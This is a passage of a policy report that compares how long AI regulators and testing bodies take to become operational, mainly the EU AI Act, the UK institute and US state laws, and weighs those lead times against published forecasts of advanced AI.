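The AI Act was in force for 24 of the 63 months between its proposal and the power to fine developers. Lawmakers wrote this delay into the June 2024 text, which Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* reproduces, and kept it when they amended the Act in 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* shows. The AI Office could not have fined a developer in 2025, however quickly it hired.

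These 24 months were therefore a legislative choice, and a different legislature could have chosen otherwise. Subtracting all of them, which leaves 39 months, would understate the unavoidable lead time because people used the waiting period to do necessary work. The Code of Practice took more than eleven months to write after the Act entered into force, and the office spent much of the period without a head for its safety unit. If the power to fine had begun in August 2024, the office could hardly have used it well. Someone who thinks developers deserve final guidance before they face fines would put the minimum at 51 months, when the Code appeared. The unavoidable part of the delay lies somewhere between 39 and 63 months, and we can't narrow that range from the dates alone.

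Lawmakers originally chose to apply the high-risk rules to systems in the listed areas from August 2026, 63 months after the proposal. They then added 16 months because the standards and national authorities were late. The institutions' missed deadline is much better evidence of difficulty than the original wait, which lawmakers chose.

Even so, the second delay was partly a choice, because it depended on a judgement about whether having the rules early was worth the extra cost. In the amending law, the European Union explains that delays in finishing standards and setting up authorities risked raising the cost of complying with the rules "in a way that does not justify maintaining their initial date". Lawmakers more worried about high-risk systems might have accepted that cost or paid for more people to finish the standards. Governments could avoid nearly all the delays they call unavoidable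 if they were willing to accept higher costs.

The legislative stage could also be somewhat shorter. The amending law took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 for the original Act. Most of that difference arose because negotiators had far less to agree on, and because the high-risk rules would have applied in August 2026 if they had failed to agree. The Council took more than 19 months to settle its position on the original Act, and Parliament took almost 26.

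The final formal steps make a better comparison because they are much the same for any EU law. The original Act took four months to go from Parliament's vote to publication, while the amending law took less than six weeks. The amending law also took effect sooner after publication, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original was much longer and needed more legal and linguistic checking, but the EU could probably have saved some of that time if it had been in a hurry.

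Statutory deadlines will distort future measurements in another way. Under the amended Act, a national authority can ask the AI Office to act against an AI system that only the office supervises, and the office has up to four months to say what it intends to do. If most replies arrive in the fourth month, response times will mostly reflect the deadline rather than how long the office needs to assess a request.

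### Milestones that overlap

Institutions often work on several of the seven milestones at once, so adding the durations of separate stages can give too large a total. For example, the Commission founded the AI Office seven weeks before Parliament approved the AI Act. The Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, and the AI Office took 30 months from its founding to gain the power to fine. These add up to 69 months, but the whole process took 63 because the office was founded six months before the Act entered into force.

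Some bodies also reach their milestones in an unexpected order. According to Uuk, the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies, campaigners and other outsiders, elected its co-chairs and adopted its rules of procedure only on 16 November 2026. That was 27 months after the Act entered into force and three months after the Commission gained the power to fine. Requiring every body under the Act to be fully organised would add those three months to the lead time, although the forum only advises and the Commission was sending formal requests without it.

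When stages overlap, speeding one up shortens the total lead time only if something else is waiting for it. Faster hiring at the AI Office would have made it better prepared in August 2026 but would not have moved the date. Faster work on the high-risk standards might have prevented a postponement.

### Institutions that borrow from older ones

California could enforce SB 53 within three months, American agencies prepared their cyber-testing framework in two, and Italy's data protection authority acted against OpenAI about four months after ChatGPT's release. These times are short partly because they exclude the years earlier governments spent building the offices that did the work.

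Those years count for a government that would have to build a privacy regulator first. A government that already has a capable one only needs time to give it new work, so the short figures are a reasonable guide. An estimate should give both lead times, though the one that includes building the regulator is much harder to find, because it is rarely clear when an old institution became good at its job.

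The British institute is a middle case because it had money and the support of an existing department but had to find nearly all its testers. For a rich country in the same position, its lead time of less than ten months is probably a better guide than the American framework's.

### What a handful of cases can show

Four of the laws above have a measurable time from enactment to the point where fines are possible. It was 3 months in California, about 19 in New York and 26 in the EU. In South Korea, fines are still not possible after about 24 months. The Kaplan-Meier median for the four is 19 months. Excluding California is defensible because its law created no regulator, and doing so raises the median by more than a third, to 26 months.

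The invented example is just as fragile. If the regulator that acted at 30 months had not acted, the estimated share without a penalty would have stayed at 0.6 and the median could not have been estimated. With only five regulators, the standard error of the estimate at 30 months is about 0.24, so the data are compatible with a share without a penalty anywhere from almost zero to about three-quarters.

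Adding cases from other fields would enlarge the sample, but an online platform regulator or an aviation authority may differ from an AI regulator in ways that affect how long it takes to build. For now, it is better to publish each duration with its start and endpoint than to publish an average. An average is least trustworthy when it mixes different endpoints, such as a law's entry into force in one country and a testing body's first evaluation in another. With the individual durations, readers can look at the institutions most like the one they want to build.

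## How the endpoint changes arguments about AI risk

Whether an institution is operational depends on the task, just as whether a person is qualified depends on the job. A public body may be able to warn ministers about an AI model years before anyone can order a company to withdraw it. If people don't say which task they mean, they can agree on every date in the body's history and still disagree about whether it is operational.

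### Operational for what

Arguments about dangerous AI mostly concern three functions: warning a government, setting rules for developers and stopping a release. An institution is operational for one of these functions if it has the authority, access and staff needed to perform it, and has shown that it can.

| Function | Authority | Access | Staff | Demonstrated performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
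| Warning | None if developers cooperate; otherwise a right to demand models and information | Models before release; reports of incidents | Technical testers, and someone ministers listen to | Tests of several successive models, with findings that reached ministers before release |
| Setting rules | A legal mandate to write rules or approve them | Knowledge of how developers work | Lawyers and technical specialists | Rules that companies had time to follow, and at least one successful revision |
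| Stopping a release | A power to block or suspend a model that would survive a court challenge | The model, before release if possible | Testers, investigators and lawyers who can act within days | An order that a company obeyed, or a realistic rehearsal |

The table allows a rehearsal because a good regulator might go years without encountering a model it needs to stop. Officials could pick a model, ask for access without warning, and time how long it takes them to reach a decision and draft an order that a judge could review.

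By this definition, the EU's AI Office was arguably operational for setting rules in March 2026, since most leading developers had signed the Code of Practice. It was not operational for stopping a release, because its enforcement powers had not taken effect. By December it had the authority to restrict or recall a model but had not shown that it could do so. Britain's AI Security Institute has been operational for warning since about the end of 2024, but has no power to set rules or stop a release.

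In June 2026, an export-control directive from the US Commerce Department in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. This showed that a government can quickly take a model off the market with powers it already has. But the models were already public, and one order is weak evidence that the department could pick the right model to stop.

### Convenient functions

This definition may seem too easy to satisfy. A minister with a small testing team could announce that the country's AI institution is operational for warning and avoid discussing its other functions. A critic could dismiss the same team because it can't recall a model.

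A definition of an institution's function should start from the danger the institution is meant to address. Someone who fears the release of a model that helps terrorists make a virus, for example, needs more than a test result. The function should also be one that the institution could fail to perform. "Coordinating the government's approach to AI" is a poor function by this standard, because almost any series of meetings would count as success.

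Britain was able to publish test results after 13 months, but this does not show that other governments can wait and see whether they need the power to stop a release. The argument can seem sound when it is stated only as Britain having built an AI safety institution in 13 months, because that wording leaves out what the institution could do. Leaving out the function also leads to the opposite error, which is to use the AI Act's 63 months as evidence that a government starting now could not have testers at work before 2032.

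No definition can stop the minister from replying that official ignorance is the only serious danger. But this is a claim about AI risk, so people can compare it with the evidence. After the hacks of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission what their models had done, and the harder question was whether the law allowed anyone to require changes. So the objection is partly right. People can still choose a function that suits them, but they have to do it openly and defend a view about what could go wrong.

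### Two institutions begun in January 2027

Suppose a government starts to build two institutions in January 2027. The first is a testing body that takes 13 months, the time Britain took from announcing its taskforce to publishing its first results. The second is a regulator that takes 63 months, the time the EU took from proposing the AI Act to gaining the power to fine model developers. The testing body can evaluate models by February 2028, and the regulator can fine model developers by April 2032.

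Both dates are optimistic. Britain needed about 19 months to show that it could test successive models reliably, and the same timeline would move the first date to August 2028. The regulator would have powers in April 2032 but would not yet have shown that it could use them.

Several recent forecasts give dates to compare with these. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

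In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 and thinks it could happen as early as 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation, as Patel reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

The latest date comes from a panel of AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before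 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050.

| Forecast | Date | Testing body, February 2028 | Enforcement powers, April 2032 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | Likely in 2027 | Too late | Too late |
| AI matches the best experts in every field (Patel) | By 2030 | In time, unless it arrives early | Too late |
| Full automation (Erdil, in Patel) | Median 2040 | In time | In time |
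| AGI as defined for the panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | Median 2050, if before 2100 | In time | In time |

The choice of endpoint changes the answer only for dates between February 2028 and April 2032. Under the first forecast, a government that begins in January 2027 would be too late with either institution, and would need to rely on existing bodies or slow development. Under the last two, it could start either institution a few years later and still be ready by the median date.

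These forecasts concern different capabilities, and none of them predicts when AI will become dangerous. A superhuman AI researcher might stay inside a well-secured laboratory and harm nobody for some time. A model could be dangerous long before it can do every office job, as the hacks of July 2026 suggest. The first and last rows are more than twenty years apart partly because the forecasters disagree about the pace of progress and partly because they were asked different questions.

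The forecasts can also go out of date quickly. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI. Even in their most aggressive model, Lifland and colleagues had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large effect by November. In three months their forecast moved by about a year, which is nearly the testing body's whole lead time. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would overturn the main conclusion.

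The panel's dates may be too late. The experts answered in April and May 2026, and their median prediction was that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A model nearly reaching the predicted level months early is a reason to give more weight to the earlier part of the panel's range, although one such result doesn't refute a forecast for 2050.

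### Forecasts closer to danger

Paul Christiano, the former head of AI safety at the American institute, made a more alarming forecast in November 2026. He told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that, without a slowdown, there was a one in three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year. If it did, both institutions would be too late. The forecast is about AI's capability and doesn't estimate how likely AI is to use it.

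A second survey of the expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about major events, defined as those in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of one by the end of 2050. If one occurred, the experts gave a one in four chance that it would happen by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Multiplying these medians gives rough estimates of 16 per cent by 2031 and 31 per cent by 2035. On these estimates, a regulator that gained its powers in April 2032 would have roughly a one in six chance of doing so after the first such event.

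That is probably the best available estimate for this purpose, but it has two weaknesses. First, forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, and the power to stop releases might not prevent an error by an electric utility that had installed a legal system. Second, the forecasters presumably allowed for the laws and regulators they expected. If so, the estimate already includes some effect of the institutions whose timing it is meant to inform.

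The panel also gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030, two years before the hypothetical regulator is ready. The forecasters who expected early action mentioned the EU's existing powers under Article 93. A testing body that opens in 2028 could therefore be more useful than its lack of powers suggests, if another part of government can act on its warnings.

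### Why the averages are not enough

An institution can be ready on average and still have a substantial chance of being late. The probability of being ready depends on how likely each lead time is, and on how likely danger is to hold off for that long:

P(ready) = the sum, over every possible lead time l, of P(L = l) × P(T ≥ s + l)

As before, s is the date building starts, L is the lead time, and T is the date from which people need the institution. This version assumes that L and T are independent.

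In an invented example, building an institution takes either two years or eight, with equal probability. Danger arrives after three years with a probability of 40 per cent, and after twenty years otherwise. An institution built in two years is always ready in time, but one that takes eight is ready only if danger takes twenty, so the probability of being ready is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80 per cent. The 20 per cent chance of being late is not visible in the averages, which are five years for building and 13.2 years for danger, a gap of more than eight years.

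Now suppose building the institution always takes exactly five years. The average lead time hasn't changed, but the institution is never ready for an early danger, and the probability of being ready falls to 60 per cent. In the first version, uncertainty about the lead time helped because there was some chance of finishing within three years. So a government can't work out its chances of being ready from the two averages alone, even if both are accurate.

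Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, about eight years after the April 2032 regulator. But Erdil also gives around a 20 per cent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) will produce systems more competent than any human expert. If that is the danger, the regulator has at least a 20 per cent chance of being late. The expert panel's figures imply about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, and presumably a smaller chance by 2032. Someone who read only the two medians would conclude that governments had little reason to hurry under either forecast.

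Lead times and the timing of danger are probably also related. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of major risks, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a catastrophe. If fast progress frightens politicians into moving quickly, building will tend to take two years when danger comes after three, and the 80 per cent in the example could rise to 100. If fast progress instead overwhelms officials, or raises salaries until no regulator can hire, the figure could fall to 60.

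In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Caleb Watney favours policies that are good across as many timelines as possible. That is a better rule than planning for the median, although it doesn't determine how much a government should spend preparing for something that has a 10 or 20 per cent chance of happening.

### Slow politics and fast AI

In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares politics to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei worries that in the several years Congress may take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks AI could reach that point if current trends continue for only another year or two.

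Amodei has come to favor strong powers early. In 2023 and 2024 he thought a law written ahead of time would probably impose pointless requirements and miss the most serious risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, such as California's SB 53. He now wants qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

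In this report's terms, Amodei has moved from wanting institutions that are operational for warning to wanting ones that can stop a release. A bill introduced in January 2026 that moved at the AI Act's pace would not produce enforcement powers until April 2031, well after the date he fears. One introduced in April 2023 would have produced them in July 2028. The years spent on transparency may have led to a better proposal, but they also used up time, which is short by his own forecast. His plan now depends on Congress moving much faster than the EU did, or on giving the new powers to an agency that is already operational.

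Amodei runs a company the law would regulate, and demanding testing requirements could burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic. But the law would also let the government block Anthropic's products, so self-interest doesn't obviously explain the proposal.

### Building capacity before rules

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, propose that governments prepare for advanced AI before settling what the rules should be. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. They argue that advanced AI may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what form its risks will take, and that "institutional lead times are long" because recruiting experts, arranging secure testing and designing lawful powers take years.

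Many of their recommendations serve the warning function. They want developers to report to a government office that can keep secrets, legal protection for employees who disclose serious risks, and more government testing. They think this would cost companies little. They estimate that a US reporting rule proposed during the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. A government can create this kind of capacity at little cost, but can also lose it easily. The proposed rule never took effect, and the government dropped it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

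The weak point of the plan is the delay between deciding to regulate and having the power to do it. If a government spends five years building an excellent testing body and only then proposes a law to stop dangerous releases, it may still wait most of another 63 months for the powers. Skilled staff would shorten some of that work, but they can't pass the law. Winter and Bullock partly anticipate this problem. They want institutions to have flexible powers in advance, and suggest "if-then commitments", rules passed early by a legislature that take effect only if a specified event occurs.

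Such rules would let legislatures finish their slow work before the danger appeared. But sceptics of regulation will object most to this part of the plan, because the government would hold the power even while it lay dormant. Bullock (2026) admits that, to a libertarian, the proposal may look like giving the government a hammer and trusting it not to imagine nails, and says he can't promise that nobody will abuse it. A narrow trigger would reduce the risk of abuse but make it more likely that the power stays dormant in an emergency nobody foresaw. The plan is strongest for warning, where the downsides are small. It can be used to stop a release only if a legislature is willing to decide early what would count as an emergency.

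### Early institutions that are badly designed

Some people doubt that anyone knows enough to design these institutions yet. Wallsten (2026) argues in *AI Governance* that the central problem is the lack of "intellectual frameworks to think clearly about it". If so, a government that starts early enough to finish on time may still build the wrong institution.

One precedent that Winter and Bullock cite is the American Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Another is SB 1047, a Californian bill from 2024 that applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Even though that figure leaves out other costs, the bill probably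 would not have covered the model.

The AI Act supports the same worry, though less obviously. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models only during the negotiations, so an Act passed within a year would have given the EU no power over the models behind ChatGPT. Enow's *The 30-Day problem* argues more generally that slow democratic procedures often reveal risks that a rushed process overlooks.

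Even so, the risk of a bad design doesn't always make waiting the better choice. In another invented example, a regulator takes five years to build. If work starts in 2027, there is a 40 per cent chance that the design will be poor and the government will have to spend another five years rebuilding the regulator. If work starts in 2030, when people understand the risks better, that chance is 10 per cent. The table gives the probability that a sound regulator exists when danger arrives.

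| Danger arrives | Start in 2027 | Start in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2033 | 60% | 0% |
| 2036 | 60% | 90% |
| 2038 | 100% | 90% |
| 2041 | 100% | 100% |

Waiting is better only if danger arrives between 2035 and 2037. This result depends on how easily the government can replace a bad law. If the law attracts defenders and takes ten years to replace, waiting is better for any danger that arrives between 2035 and 2042. The example also leaves out the harm that bad rules do in the meantime, such as keeping useful products off the market.

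How much bad design matters also depends on the institution's function. A testing body can replace a poor test before the next model comes out, but changing a poor definition in a statute may require a new statute. The fear of bad design is therefore a strong argument against putting technical details into law early, but a weak one against hiring testers. For powers to stop a release, the argument's strength falls in between. A legislature can grant the power in general terms and leave the technical thresholds to a body that can revise them, which is close to what both Enow and Winter and Bullock suggest. Unelected officials would then make more of the important decisions.

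### Slow change and resilience

Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects on society to come more slowly because people and organisations take time to change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. On this view, even an accurate forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would be little help in predicting when society needs a particular regulator.

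This is a good reason not to treat a capability forecast as a value for T, but it is more persuasive for some dangers than others. An AI system can't wreck a power grid's control room until the operator installs it, so slow adoption gives a regulator time. But an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out, and the hacks of July 2026 didn't depend on customers adopting anything, because they happened during the companies' own testing.

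Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, stopping one release will often achieve little, because an attacker can use another model. They put more weight on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defence. An institution could be operational for resilience if, for example, it had shown that hospitals could keep treating patients through a cyberattack. Resilience helps whichever company's model caused the damage, though it would help much less against a harm from which nobody could recover.

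Resilience also takes time to build. If hospitals and utilities are slow to adopt AI, they will probably be slow to adopt better defences too. Kapoor and colleagues are relatively calm about the speed of AI's effects because they expect slow adoption, but slow adoption is also a reason to start building resilience early.

### Who gains from an early or late endpoint

A late endpoint strengthens the case for governments to act now, because it makes the lead time longer. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio replies to those who think AGI is decades away that "legislation, regulatory bodies and treaties require many years, if not decades". This may be right for treaties, and a treaty is the correct endpoint if controlling AI requires one. But these institutions have very different lead times, and a reader could easily conclude that a government needs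 decades to set up a team of testers.

An early endpoint, such as Britain's first published test results, helps people who want to wait, because it suggests that a government can respond once the danger is clear. It also helps governments, because a minister can open an institute within one term and leave the first difficult order to a successor.

Opponents of regulation can also cite a late endpoint. If enforcement powers can't arrive before 2032 and danger is likely sooner, they can argue that there is no point in starting to build an institution. Supporters of a pause can use the same dates to argue for postponing the danger until an institution is ready. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, but they base their case on the difficulty of controlling advanced AI and the risk of theft, not on how long it takes to build a regulator.

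One way to check any of these arguments is to repeat it with the other endpoint. If the danger comes in 2027, a government starting in January 2027 would have neither institution ready in time, and if it comes in 2050, there is time for both. If it comes in 2030, the argument depends on whether a warning would be enough, and its proponent has to explain who would act on that warning and with what powers.
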